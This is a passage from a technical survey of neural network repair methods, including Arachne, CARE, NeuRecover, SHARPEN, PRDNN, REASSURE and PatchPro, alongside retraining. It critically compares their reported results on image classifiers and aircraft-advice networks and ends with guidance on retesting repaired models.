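They count a repair as successful if it corrects at least one failure and breaks none of the 200 sampled successes. On CIFAR-10, 80% of attempts on cats mistaken for dogs met this standard, although the average attempt corrected only 49% of its five failures. Breaking none of 200 images is also limited evidence of safety. Even for a random sample that played no part in the search, that result would be compatible with breaking up to about 1.5% of all the images the network gets right. On the CIFAR-10 test images, Arachne broke 1.4%.

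Small losses can add up over several repairs. In the last experiment, Sohn and colleagues tried to repair 20 failures in a fully trained CIFAR-10 network one after another, keeping each successful patch. Arachne repaired 15 of them. Accuracy on 5,000 other test images fell from 72.3% to 70.0%, a net loss of about 115 correct answers. The effect of individual patches on accuracy varied a lot. One that stopped the network from misclassifying a horse as a car raised accuracy by 0.28 percentage points, while one for a deer mistaken for a bird lowered it by 0.64. These results support using Arachne as Sohn and colleagues propose, as a temporary fix until engineers can retrain the network properly.

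### The later version of Arachne

An earlier version of Arachne searched for new weights with a particle swarm. The peer-reviewed journal version, *Arachne*, uses differential evolution instead, which is how You and colleagues describe the tool in their 2025 comparison of repair methods. Both versions take input-output pairs as the specification, localise some weights and search for new values.

In 2019, the aim of localisation was to find weights likely to be responsible for the error. The journal version instead describes Arachne as looking for weights "on which it can generate effective patches". This aim is more realistic, since changing a weight can help correct an error that the weight did not cause.

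According to the abstract, the new version can fix specific misclassifications on several benchmarks. This doesn't show whether differential evolution improved on particle swarm, which would require comparing the two optimisers on the same weights with the same fitness function. The 27.5% reduction came from the particle swarm version.

### CARE: forcing neurons to a value

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022) introduced CARE in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*. It searches for faults in all the hidden layers instead of only the weights into the last one. They developed it for three kinds of fault: unfair decisions, backdoors and violations of safety rules.

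To find out how much a neuron contributes to a fault, CARE forces its output to a fixed value β, runs the network on a sample of inputs and averages y, a measure of the bad behaviour:

attribution = E[ y | do(x = β) ]

The "do" means that the tool sets the value of neuron x directly instead of relying on inputs that happen to produce it. Otherwise, a neuron could appear to cause a failure when an earlier neuron causes both the failure and that neuron's activity. For a backdoor, y is the score of the class that the attacker chose. For unfairness, y is the difference between the network's scores for two people who differ only in a protected feature, such as gender.

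Sun and colleagues argue that gradients capture only correlation and so are less suitable for finding causes. This seems too harsh, since a gradient does measure the effect of changing a neuron's value, though only by a very small amount. Setting the neuron to a distant value can reveal effects that the gradient misses.

CARE selects the 10% of neurons with the highest attribution and adjusts their weights with a swarm of 20 particles. The fitness, which the swarm minimises, is

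fitness = (1 − α) × bad behaviour + α × (1 − accuracy)

Both parts are shares between 0 and 1, so the balance between them no longer depends on the number of inputs of each kind. If bad behaviour is measured as the share of failures left unrepaired, and accuracy as the share of successes kept, candidate A from the earlier example beats B unless α is above 0.94. Sun and colleagues chose α separately for each task, with values from 0.1 to 0.8.

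In the description of CARE's swarm, every particle starts at the original weights with zero velocity. Every term in the update rule is then zero, so the swarm can never move. Since CARE did change the networks, the software presumably adds some variation that the description omits.

In the fairness tests, CARE reduced the largest difference between groups in the probability of a favourable prediction by 28% to 99%, with an average of 61.9%. Accuracy fell by up to three percentage points. In three of the six cases, the difference still exceeded the 1% limit that Sun and colleagues had set, although they say that CARE repaired all the networks.

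For backdoors, the attack success rate fell from over 98% to less than 1%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Sun and colleagues assumed that the tester doesn't know the attacker's trigger, so they used an approximate reconstruction of it. They appear to have guided the swarm and measured the result with the same reconstruction and the same test images, so the attack may succeed more often than this on new images with the real trigger.

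The safety tests used three small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Repair cut the violation rate to 0.65% or less on 10,000 inputs that had all violated a safety rule, and another 10,000 that the original network had handled correctly stayed correct.

To test the localisation, Sun and colleagues ran the same swarm with the same time limit on neurons chosen in other ways and on all the weights at once. The table shows the reduction in the fault and, in brackets, the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

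| Fault | Causal | Gradient | Random | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, traffic signs | 100% (0.0) | 1.7% (0.3) | 0.5% (0.5) | 39.0% (0.6) |
| Racial bias, income prediction | 72.2% (3.2) | 99.5% (12.2) | 99.5% (14.2) | 100% (13.2) |
| Unsafe advice, one aircraft network | 99.4% (0.0) | 0.0% (0.0) | 2.1% (0.0) | 57.1% (0.0) |

Localisation clearly helped with the backdoor and the unsafe advice. On racial bias, the other choices of weights reduced the measured bias more but lost more accuracy. A network that gives everyone the same answer is perfectly fair by this measure, so it is easy to remove bias by making the network less useful. Changing randomly chosen neurons was enough to remove the bias, and causal localisation helped by preserving accuracy.

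### NeuRecover: learning from the training history

Arachne chooses weights using only the network's failures, so it may pick some that many correct answers depend on. Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022), in *NEURECOVER*, tried to avoid this by using copies of the network saved during training. Their tool, NeuRecover, compares the network after the last epoch (a complete pass through the training data) with the copy from one epoch earlier. It picks out "lost" images, which the network got right before the last epoch and wrong after it, and "gained" images, which went from wrong to right.

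A weight is a good target for repair if it changed a lot during that epoch and affects the lost images, but does not strongly affect the gained ones. NeuRecover ranks the weights by how much they changed, and by gradient and forward impact for each group of images. It takes the top weights from each of the five rankings and combines them:

targets = (gradient, lost ∩ impact, lost) ∩ changed, minus (gradient, gained ∩ impact, gained)

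For example, suppose weights 2, 3 and 4 rank highly on both measures for the lost images, but only 3 and 4 changed much. If weight 4 also ranks highly on both measures for the gained images, NeuRecover leaves it unchanged and repairs only weight 3. The tool selects weights this way in all the fully connected layers, then searches with a particle swarm, as the 2019 version of Arachne does.

Tokui and colleagues also changed the fitness to use shares instead of counts:

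fitness = (share patched + 1)/(loss on failures + 1) + α (share intact + 1)/(loss on successes + 1)

With α = 1, A scores 2.83 and B scores 2.15, so A, which repairs something, ranks higher. With α = 5, A scores 9.33 and B scores 9.42, so B, which repairs nothing, ranks higher again. Tokui and colleagues used α = 1 for general repair and α = 5 for repairing one specific type of error.

NeuRecover also samples the successes with the largest error between the predicted and correct values, whereas Arachne samples them at random. The high-error images are closest to being misclassified, so a patch that keeps them right will probably keep easier ones right too.

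The tests covered nine networks: three designs, each trained separately on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Fashion-MNIST. Repair used a fifth of the original training images. The table averages the published results over all nine. The break rate is the share of the original network's correct answers that the repaired network gets wrong.

| Version of NeuRecover | Repair rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 11.1% | 3.8% |
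| Does not spare weights that affect gained images | 13.8% | 5.4% |
| Uses Arachne's fitness | 23.6% | 15.6% |

The fitness function affected the results much more than the training history did, although the training history is the paper's main idea. Leaving the weights responsible for recent gains unchanged prevented some regressions, but it also prevented some repairs.

Arachne's fitness protected the successes too strongly in the example but led to many regressions in the experiments, because the balance between its two terms depends on the sample. If the CIFAR-10 networks made errors on the repair images about as often as on the test images, there were roughly 1,900 to 4,200 failures to repair. With enough failures, the first term outweighs the second, and the search breaks correct answers to gain repairs. The most accurate network, which got 96% of the traffic signs right, had the fewest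 failures. On that network, Arachne's fitness broke only 0.3% of correct answers, compared with 1.7% for the new fitness.

The repair and break rates have different denominators, so a repair rate of 16.7% and a break rate of 4.1% can represent about the same number of images. NeuRecover had these rates on VGG16, a CIFAR-10 network that got 8,088 of the 10,000 test images right. It repaired about 320 images and broke about 330. NeuRecover raised accuracy on only two of the nine networks, whereas retraining with the repair images raised it on all nine. Retraining also broke fewer correct answers than NeuRecover did on three networks.

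NeuRecover does better when the aim is to correct one type of error with few side effects. In the next table, each cell gives the share of targeted failures repaired, followed by the break rate over all classes. The targeted failures were cats mistaken for dogs on CIFAR-10 and shirts mistaken for T-shirts on Fashion-MNIST. Tokui and colleagues reimplemented Arachne for the comparison because its code was not available.

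| Network | NeuRecover | Arachne | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 layers | 12.4% / 1.8% | 37.6% / 6.5% | 35.9% / 12.7% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 4.6% / 0.5% | 33.2% / 3.7% | 17.3% / 4.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG19 | 2.0% / 0.2% | 70.3% / 15.7% | 9.2% / 2.3% |

NeuRecover introduces very few new errors but also repairs very few, as expected with α = 5. Tokui and colleagues argue that this caution is worthwhile in safety-critical work, where engineers may have to investigate every new failure even if overall accuracy has improved. A tester who needs to fix most of the targeted errors would find it of little use on the last two networks.

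### SHARPEN: Shapley values and an evolution strategy

Sun, Chen and colleagues applied a similar approach to adversarial inputs in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (April 2026). Their method, SHARPEN, finds faulty neurons with Shapley values and repairs them with the evolution strategy CMA-ES.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint result among the players. A player's share is the average amount it adds over every order in which the players could join. Suppose neuron A alone raises a wrong score by 0.2, neuron B alone raises it by 0.1, and both together raise it by 0.9. A adds 0.2 if it joins first and 0.8 if it joins second, so its share is 0.5. B adds 0.1 or 0.7, so its share is 0.4. Both neurons get credit for an effect that appears mainly when they are active together, which testing each one alone would miss.

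An exact calculation is impractical for thousands of neurons. SHARPEN uses Deep SHAP, an approximation that compares each neuron's activity with its activity on reference inputs and computes all the shares in one backward pass. It does this for a clean network and a faulty one:

suspicion = | share in faulty network − share in clean network |

SHARPEN averages this over each layer to find the most suspicious layers, then picks the top neurons within them. In a test on one backdoored network, choosing 20 neurons gave the best results. Choosing fewer left out neurons that the repair needed, and choosing more made the search harder.

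The need for a clean network is a serious limitation. In the backdoor example, the clean network is the same network before the attack, and a tester who still had that copy could use it instead of repairing the attacked one. Adversarial inputs can fool a network that nobody has tampered with, so there may be no clean version to compare. For such cases, the paper gives the general idea, which is to contrast failing inputs with normal ones, but it works through the details only for backdoors.

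CMA-ES then searches for a list of changes δ to the parameters of the chosen neurons, starting from no change. It minimises a weighted sum of four terms:

- the remaining fault, divided by its initial level
- any loss of accuracy on normal inputs
- the distance between the network's internal activity on failing inputs and its original activity on normal ones, divided by its initial level
- the squared size of δ

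Dividing the measurements by their initial levels keeps differences in scale from affecting the balance between them, much as NeuRecover's shares do. The tester still has to choose how much weight each one gets. For backdoors, Sun and colleagues weighted accuracy heavily and the size of δ hardly at all. CMA-ES is also practical only if localisation leaves few enough values to search.

For the adversarial tests, Sun and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method to alter images, aiming to make the networks classify CIFAR-10 pictures as "airplane" and traffic signs as a 20 km/h speed limit. They repaired the networks with some of the successful images and tested them with the rest. The table gives the percentage changes after repair. IR adjusts influential neurons by gradient descent, and PIAT is a form of adversarial training.

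| Method | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, GTSRB | Accuracy, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHARPEN | −95.0% | −0.66% | −99.8% | −0.37% |
| CARE | −90.1% | −2.05% | −96.2% | −2.04% |
| IR | −99.9% | −14.38% | −86.2% | −7.93% |
| PIAT | −82.4% | 0.00% | −73.5% | −3.16% |

The CIFAR-10 attack success rate was 80% before the repair, so a 95% reduction leaves about 4%. SHARPEN has the best balance in the table, but an attack counts as successful only if the network gives the attacker's chosen label. A picture of a cat therefore counts as repaired if its label changes from the attacker's "airplane" to "ship", which is still wrong. Sun and colleagues also made the test images to fool the original network, so the results don't show how well the repaired network would resist a new search.

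SHARPEN reduced backdoor attack success by about 99% on a CIFAR-10 network and almost 100% on a GTSRB network. On a larger ImageNet network, the reductions were 87% to 100%, and in one case accuracy fell by 11.3%. SHARPEN also reduced unfairness by 78% on average, with a 1.84% loss of accuracy. Backdoor repairs took 80 seconds on average. On the ImageNet network, SHARPEN took about three minutes, while CARE took 11 hours and barely weakened the backdoor.

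The paper reports that SHARPEN beats INNER, a rival repair method, by up to 10.56% on backdoors, but the results behind this figure contain an error. In a GTSRB test, INNER is reported to raise accuracy by 19.86% from 86.89%, which would put it above 100%. If the sign is wrong and accuracy fell, SHARPEN's lead would be larger.

Sun and colleagues also tested how much of SHARPEN's success comes from the choice of neurons. With random neurons, CMA-ES reduced adversarial attack success by 0.5% instead of 95%, and backdoor success by 0.5% instead of 99%. They then kept SHARPEN's neurons and replaced CMA-ES with RACOS, which samples candidates from a shrinking region of the search space. Unfairness fell by 87% instead of 78%, but the loss of accuracy rose from 1.84% to 3.02%. They conclude that the repair depends more on finding the right neurons than on the optimiser. The evidence is incomplete,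 because they swapped the optimisers only on fairness, the task where the choice of neurons mattered least of the three. In their test on racial bias, even random neurons reduced unfairness by 36%.

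## When are retraining and provable repair used instead?

Searching for new weights suits engineers who have a few failures and little time or data. If they have plenty of data, they can retrain the network on its failures instead. If they need certainty about particular inputs, they can use provable repair, which calculates a change to the network and proves which inputs it corrects.

### Retraining on the failures

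The simplest procedure has four steps:

1. Give each failure its correct label, with a person labelling any generated pictures.
2. Add the failures to the original training data.
3. Continue training from the current weights (fine-tuning) or start again from scratch.
4. Search the new network for failures, and repeat with whatever turns up.

Leaving out the original data when correcting a network's failures can greatly reduce its accuracy. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, corrected 100 digits that an MNIST network had misclassified. Retraining with the original data raised test accuracy from 98.0% to 99.0%, while fine-tuning without it lowered accuracy to 81.9%. The 100 failures came from the 10,000 test images, so correcting them adds one percentage point by itself, and the rise doesn't show that retraining helped with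 new digits.

Retraining needs the original data, which may not be available. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, give as examples private medical records, data a company has lost and data privacy rules required it to delete. They add that retraining can take days or weeks and may introduce new errors.

### Searching afresh during training

Adversarial training makes the search part of training. Aleksander Madry and colleagues popularised this form of the objective:

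min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, L is the loss and E is the average over training examples (x, y). The inner maximum is an attack that searches for the most damaging perturbation within the budget, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed examples.

Retraining on a fixed set of failures replaces the inner maximum, the worst loss within the perturbation budget, with the loss on perturbations that worked against the old weights. Suppose two perturbations of an image, A and B, have losses of 3.0 and 1.0. Training on A lowers its loss to 0.2 but happens to raise B's to 2.5, so the worst loss falls only from 3.0 to 2.5. A new search would find B, and the next round of training would use it. The loss on an old perturbation is only a lower bound on the worst loss, so a low loss on a fixed set is weak evidence of robustness.

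Running a new search for each training image takes a lot of computation. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so at GenAttack's median of 804 queries per image, one pass through the data would take about 40 million queries. A ten-step gradient attack would need 500,000 gradient computations for the same pass, which is why adversarial training normally uses gradients.

Sensei (Gao and colleagues, 2020) uses a genetic algorithm to search for natural variations of an image instead of pixel noise, and reduces the computation this takes by spreading the search over the whole of training. *DeepRepair* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. In each epoch, the algorithm tries a small set of variants of each training image and trains the network on the worst one. The next epoch's search starts from that variant, so the search can approach the worst variant overall without testing every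 possibility. Sensei also saves time by skipping images in some epochs if the network already handles their variants well.

Yu and colleagues report that Sensei improved robustness on several image data sets, but it did badly in their own repair tests. These used images with added noise, blur or weather effects that a CIFAR-10 network had misclassified. On three kinds of blur, DeepRepair was more than six times as accurate as Sensei, so Sensei corrected fewer than 17% of the unseen failures. Yu and colleagues gave both methods the same 1,000 example failures, but the test favoured DeepRepair, which they had designed for this kind of corruption.

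### Changing the data or the architecture

DeepRepair is for cases where engineers have some failures from real use but can't simulate their cause. It uses style transfer, which redraws one picture in the visual style of another. If the network fails on foggy photographs, DeepRepair gives clear training photographs a similar look, keeps their labels and fine-tunes the network on them. It groups the failures into five clusters and mostly copies styles from images near the centre of each cluster. It also mixes in ordinary changes, such as rotations, and penalises the network for giving different answers to two altered versions of the same picture. Yu and colleagues tested DeepRepair on 15 kinds of corruption and three networks. DeepRepair beat Sensei and another repair method throughout, but AugMix, a general method of varying training images, did slightly better on the strongest network for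 several kinds of corruption. Copying the failures' style may therefore add little when the network is already good and the ordinary variations are broad enough.

*ArchRepair* (2021) changes part of the network's structure as well as its weights. It uses neuron activity and weight gradients to find the block of layers most involved in the failures, then searches for a better arrangement of operations within that block while training its weights. This could help if no choice of weights in the existing structure would produce the right answers. But it requires more training than adjusting a few weights, and doesn't guarantee that a particular failure will disappear.

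### PRDNN: solving for the smallest change

Sotoudeh and Thakur's method, PRDNN, calculates new weights directly. This is difficult because most networks contain neurons that switch on and off. A common type, the ReLU, outputs its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise. Changing a weight alters how much an active neuron contributes, but it can also alter which neurons are active. The output then responds irregularly to the weight, and finding the smallest repair becomes impractical even for one layer.

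PRDNN separates these two effects by keeping two copies of the network. The first keeps the original weights and determines which neurons are active. The second computes the output, and only its weights change. If PRDNN changes only one layer of the second copy, the output for any given input varies linearly with the changes.

For example, suppose a small network outputs −0.5 for an input of 0.5, and −1 for an input of 1.5. We want the first output to be between −1 and −0.8, and the second between −0.2 and 0. With changes a, b and c to three of the weights, the outputs become:

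output at 0.5 = −0.5 − 0.5a

output at 1.5 = −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c

A linear programme finds the smallest total change that meets linear conditions like these. Here the answer is a = 0.6, b = 1.13 and c = 0, which gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2. For a classifier, the conditions require the right class to score higher than every other class.

PRDNN guarantees that the repaired network gives the right answer for every listed input, and that no smaller change to the repaired layer would achieve this. If no change to that layer can correct every listed input, PRDNN proves it. It guarantees nothing about unlisted inputs, including those the network answered correctly before the repair.

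Sotoudeh and Thakur used PRDNN to repair a network that recognised only 18.6% of 752 difficult photographs. The repaired network recognised all 752, but its accuracy on about 500 ordinary photographs fell by 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning also got all 752 right, but accuracy on the ordinary photographs fell by 13.4 or 15.4 points, depending on the settings. The PRDNN figure is somewhat optimistic because it comes from repairing whichever layer gave the best accuracy on those same ordinary photographs.

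PRDNN can also repair a network for infinitely many inputs. If the same neurons stay active along a line segment, a ReLU network's output is linear there, so when both ends meet the conditions, every point between them does too. Sotoudeh and Thakur drew a line from each of 100 MNIST digits to a foggy copy and repaired the network for every degree of fog in between, which took 16,024 checks at the ends of segments. The table shows the effect on other digits, in percentage points. Before the repair, the network recognised 19.5% of the foggy digits and 96.5% of the clear ones.

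| Method | Gain on unseen foggy digits | Loss on clear digits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRDNN, second layer | 42.9 | 2.4 | 10 min 56 s |
| PRDNN, third layer | 46.0 | 5.9 | 18 s |
| Fine-tuning, larger steps | 37.7 | 31.4 | 3 s |
| Fine-tuning, smaller steps | 60.0 | 3.2 | 2 s |

Sotoudeh and Thakur emphasise that fine-tuning is sensitive to its settings, and the third row supports this. But with smaller steps, fine-tuning helped much more on unseen foggy digits than either PRDNN repair, and lost less accuracy than one of them. An engineer who mainly wants better performance in fog should try fine-tuning first. PRDNN's advantage is that it provides a proof for the 100 lines.

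The proof becomes impractical for regions with more dimensions because there are too many corners to check. A square has four corners, but the L∞ cube around a 784-pixel MNIST digit has 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶. The boundaries where neurons switch on or off add more. PRDNN therefore repairs only lines and flat, two-dimensional slices. The layer also has to be small enough, since the linear programme has a variable for each of its weights.

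Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired a five-input network that gives collision-avoidance advice to aircraft, correcting its unsafe advice on ten flat slices of the input space. The repair also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 unsafe cases outside those slices and broke none of 5,466 correct ones. The proof covers only the slices, so it does not rule out failures like the 290 that remained outside them.

### REASSURE: patching one region

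Fu and Li object that a small change to the weights can have a large effect on the network's behaviour. Their method, REASSURE, leaves the weights unchanged and adds a small patch network that acts almost only where the failure is. It finds the linear region that contains the failure, which is the set of inputs that activate the same neurons as the failing input. It then calculates the smallest linear correction that makes the whole region meet the specification.

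To confine the correction, it builds a second function, g, which is 1 inside the region and falls steeply to 0 outside. The patch adds

ReLU(p + K(g − 1)) − ReLU(−p + K(g − 1))

where K is at least as large as p can ever be in either direction. Inside the region, g − 1 is zero and the expression equals p. Where g has reached zero, both terms are zero and the patch has no effect.

In Fu and Li's example, a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 should output a number between 0 and 2. In one region its output is 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, which reaches 3 when both inputs are 1. Reducing the output by a third throughout that region would solve the problem. (The patch printed in the paper subtracts ½x₁ + ½x₂ instead. At the corner (0.2, 0.4), this lowers the output from 0 to −0.3, which breaks the specification.)

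REASSURE guarantees that the whole region meets the specification, that regions not touching it stay the same, and that no correct neighbouring region becomes incorrect. The last two guarantees require g to fall steeply enough, and Fu and Li leave how steeply to future work. The method also assumes that the tester knows the right answer for the whole region, which may cover only a tiny part of the space around an image. When REASSURE corrected the 100 misclassified test digits, accuracy rose by exactly the one percentage point that those digits account for. PRDNN also corrected them, but accuracy fell to 96.1%.

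REASSURE describes each region by its flat sides instead of listing its corners, so it can handle networks with 784 inputs. However, every repaired region adds parameters. For an ImageNet network with about 60 million parameters, starting the patch at a late layer added 500,000 on average, while starting from the pixels would have added roughly 500 million. Patching from a late layer still corrects the listed failures, but it no longer guarantees that the change stays local in terms of the original images.

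### PatchPro: repairing a whole neighbourhood

Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, try to protect an image from every perturbation within a budget, which neither PRDNN nor REASSURE aims to do. For each known adversarial input, their method, PatchPro, stores the original image and trains a separate patch for that image's neighbourhood, which is every image within the L∞ budget. When a new input falls inside a stored neighbourhood, PatchPro adds the output of that neighbourhood's patch to the network's scores.

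To train a patch, PatchPro uses DeepPoly, a verification tool, to calculate an upper bound on how far each wrong class could outscore the right one anywhere in the neighbourhood. If every bound is below zero, no attack within the neighbourhood can succeed. Gradient descent adjusts the patch to lower the bounds. If the bounds are too loose, PatchPro splits the neighbourhood in two and works on each half.

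Chi and colleagues compared PatchPro with PRDNN, REASSURE, the swarm-based CARE and an adversarial training method called TRADES. They then ran AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, against the repaired networks. The table gives the results for 200 adversarial digits, a convolutional MNIST network and a budget of 0.1.

| Method | Given inputs corrected | New attacks resisted, same 200 digits | New attacks resisted, test digits | Accuracy lost, points |
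|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 0.0% | 0.5% | 8.2% | 2.8 |
| PRDNN | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2 |
| REASSURE | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| TRADES | 91.5% | 62.0% | 53.3% | 0.4 |
| PatchPro | 100% | 100% | 98.2% | 0.0 |

PRDNN and REASSURE corrected every input on the list, as guaranteed. AutoAttack then fooled both repaired networks on all 200 digits, so even a proven correction of known adversarial inputs can leave an image as vulnerable as before.

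PatchPro's results are less impressive than they look because it already stores each repaired image and its correct label. A lookup table that returned this label for any input in the image's neighbourhood would also resist every attack on the 200 digits.

The results on test digits depend on an unrealistic assumption. For an image outside the stored neighbourhoods, PatchPro uses the patches for whichever class the original network predicts. Chi and colleagues use the clean image to choose these patches and keep them during the attack. In practice, the system would receive only the altered image, and if the attack had changed the prediction, it would choose patches for the wrong class. They suggest detecting such inputs with a separate method, but that method would be part of the defence and need testing too.

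On CIFAR-10, PatchPro's success rate against attacks on test images is 93.4% for one network and 88.3% for the other, at both budgets and with any number of repaired images. These are exactly the networks' accuracies on clean images. Patches that simply added a large amount to the score of the class predicted for the clean image would give the same result. PatchPro has no proof for CIFAR-10 or Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, because it approximates each neighbourhood from sampled attacks to save computation.

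Chi and colleagues ran all the competing methods themselves, and some of those results look wrong. On a smaller MNIST network, TRADES usually lowered accuracy by 86.8 points, to about what the network would get by always answering with the same digit. Its running time also rose with the number of images to repair, so it probably trained on only those images instead of the full training set. On 35 aircraft networks, REASSURE changed an average of 85.1% of answers on a separate test set, which is hard to reconcile with its guarantee of local changes. PRDNN changed 94.9% of answers on the same aircraft network that Sotoudeh and Thakur had repaired without breaking any of their test cases. The two teams repaired the network to meet different safety rules and measured side effects differently, but the gap is large enough that an independent comparison is needed.

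### Choosing a method

Retraining is the best default when engineers have the original data and are able to train the model again. For resistance to deliberate attacks, the right choice is adversarial training with new searches for adversarial inputs. If the failures come from fog, blur or other natural conditions, varied training images suit the problem better, and DeepRepair is worth trying when there are only about a thousand examples.

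Without the original data, the choice depends on how many failures there are and how much other behaviour can be allowed to change. Fine-tuning on the failures is fast but needs careful settings and a separate set of ordinary inputs to check for forgetting. A weight search such as Arachne can target a few failures in a large network, if engineers can accept that some may remain.

Provable repair is most useful when a short list of inputs must be right. PRDNN is suitable when the network has a layer of manageable size and users can tolerate changes in its behaviour on other inputs. REASSURE is better if that behaviour must stay the same, provided that the network uses ReLU or similar neurons and the patches don't become too large. Proofs of safety rules that cover whole ranges of inputs are practical mainly for small networks with few input variables, such as those that advise aircraft.

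## How should a repaired model be retested?

Any repair method produces a new network, so test results for the old one no longer apply. A tester should first check the inputs that the repair was meant to fix, then unseen inputs with the same fault, ordinary test data, new attacks, and finally other corruptions and groups of people. Every check after the first needs inputs that were not used in the repair, so the tester has to set them aside before the repair starts.

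### Setting data aside

You et al. used four separate sets: a training set to produce the original network, a repair set to supply the failures to fix, a validation set to choose between versions of the repaired network, and a test set to measure the chosen version. For CIFAR-10, they kept 5,000 of the 50,000 training images for validation and split the 10,000 standard test images evenly between repair and testing.

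Data leakage occurs when information from the test set influences the repair. You et al. point to earlier studies that repaired networks with validation or test images, or used the test set where they should have used a validation set. Picking the repaired version with the best test score can make a repair look better than it is. For example, if 20 versions were no better than the original and each changed the outcome on 350 of 10,000 test images, chance alone would typically move a version's accuracy by about 0.19 percentage points. If the versions' changes were unrelated, the best of the 20 would score about 0.35 points higher than the original.

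The ImageNet test by You and colleagues has a milder problem. They started from a pretrained network and drew their validation images from the ImageNet training set, which the network had probably learned from. Networks do unusually well on images they have learned from, so this validation set may be a poor way to tell which repair does less damage. The final test images were separate.

A less obvious leak occurs when a search produces many altered copies of one photograph, and some go into the repair set and others into the test set. The test then partly measures whether the network has memorised that photograph. The tester should therefore assign each original photograph to a set before the search begins and keep all its altered copies there. Images from a generative network have no original, so the tester can keep everything from one search run in the same set.

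### Repaired inputs and others like them

The first check is to run the repaired network on every failure in the repair set. It has to answer each one correctly, since a changed answer can still be wrong. Networks repaired with provable methods pass this check by design, so passing it is little evidence of how they behave on any other input.

The next check uses unseen inputs that show the same fault, such as other cats that the original network mistook for dogs, or other photographs taken in fog. The tester should define the fault before seeing the results, because it is easy to redefine it afterwards to fit whatever the repair corrected. For adversarial inputs, Chi and colleagues collected ten more near each repaired image. These show whether a repair extends beyond one exact perturbation, but they come from the same photographs, so a tester also needs adversarial copies of photographs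 outside the repair set.

Specific faults can be rare. CIFAR-10's test set has 1,000 cat images. If a network mistakes 2% of them for dogs, there are only 20 failures to retest, and each one changes the repair rate by five percentage points.

### Counting repairs and regressions

The tester compares the original and repaired networks input by input on ordinary test data. In this example, the original network gets 9,000 of 10,000 inputs right. The repair fixes 200 of the 1,000 errors and breaks 150 correct answers.

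| | Repaired network right | Repaired network wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network right | 8,850 | 150 | 9,000 |
| Original network wrong | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,050 | 950 | 10,000 |

The main measures are:

repair rate = errors fixed / original errors = 200 / 1,000 = 20%

negative flip rate = correct answers broken / all test inputs = 150 / 10,000 = 1.5%

change in accuracy = (errors fixed − correct answers broken) / all test inputs = 50 / 10,000 = 0.5 percentage points

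Accuracy rises only from 90% to 90.5%, but the result has changed for 350 inputs, of which 200 are now right and 150 are now wrong. These 150 regressions may matter more than one would expect from their number. You et al. give the example of doctors who are used to how a diagnostic model behaves. They may rely on their experience with the old model and not recognise the updated model's new mistakes.

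The tester multiplies the repair rate by the original error rate to get the share of all inputs that were repaired, then subtracts the negative flip rate, which is also a share of all inputs. Here, 20% × 10% = 2%, and subtracting 1.5% gives the 0.5-point gain.

The formula for the repair rate in You and colleagues divides by all test inputs, which would give 2% in the example, but their published values must be shares of the errors. Their MNIST network was wrong on 105 of 5,000 test images (2.1%), and they report a repair rate of 27.3% for HybridRepair, a method that fine-tunes on newly labelled data. That rate would mean 1,365 repairs if it were a share of all the test images, which is more than the number of errors, whereas as a share of the errors it means about 29.

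They also define regressions in two ways. Their general definition is the probability that the repaired network is wrong, given that the original was right. In the example, this would be 150 / 9,000 = 1.67%. The formula for their experiments divides by all inputs, which gives 1.5%. The gap is small for an accurate network, but at 50% accuracy the first figure would be double the second.

### Changes away from the repair

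A repair can also shift a network's scores without changing any labels. Fu and Li measure this shift by finding the largest change in any class's probability between the original and repaired networks for each input, then averaging over all the inputs. They also report an L2 version. If "horse" falls from 90% to 88% and no other class changes more, the difference for that input is 0.02. With two classes, a fall from 51% to 49% also gives 0.02 but changes the label, so this measure can't replace the count of regressions.

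Fu and Li calculate the average both on ordinary data and on random points near the repaired inputs. They initially say that the average near the repaired inputs measures locality, or how well a repair confines its changes, but they use the average on ordinary data when they discuss their results. Ordinary data is the better choice, since any repair has to change the output near the failure.

After REASSURE repaired a network on 100 MNIST digits, the network's outputs on ordinary data differed from the original outputs by 0.0011 on average, compared with 0.0916 for PRDNN. The ordinary data were all 70,000 training and test images, including the 100 used for the repair. If the outputs for those 100 images changed by 0.77 on average, they would account for REASSURE's entire figure. PRDNN's figure is too large to explain this way, so PRDNN must have changed many other outputs. To measure changes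 outside the repair, a tester should leave the repaired inputs out of the average.

Fu and Li also measure the negative side effect, the share of correct linear regions outside the patch that become incorrect. They repaired a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, correcting its advice for an intruder approaching from the left. They then checked 79 correct regions for an intruder approaching from the right. PRDNN broke up to 8% of them, or about six regions, and REASSURE broke none. This was an easy test for REASSURE, whose corrections fade to zero a short distance from the repaired region. A harder test would sample points just outside that region, where the correction is still fading.

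Some data have no labels to show whether a change is good or bad. Chi and colleagues had no such labels for their aircraft networks, so they counted every input on which the original and repaired networks gave different advice. The count is a reasonable measure of disruption, but it also penalises a repair for correcting errors outside the repair set.

### Running the search again

The old adversarial inputs are the ones that a particular search found against the old weights. A repair can correct all of them by moving the decision boundary slightly, and leave other errors just as close to the original image. Replaying them therefore proves little about robustness, as the comparison with PatchPro showed. Chi and colleagues also tried other adversarial inputs near the same 200 digits, again with the convolutional network and an L∞ budget of 0.1:

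| Method | Given adversarial inputs corrected | Other adversarial inputs near the same digits corrected | Digits that resisted a new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| REASSURE | 100% | 13.0% | 0.0% |
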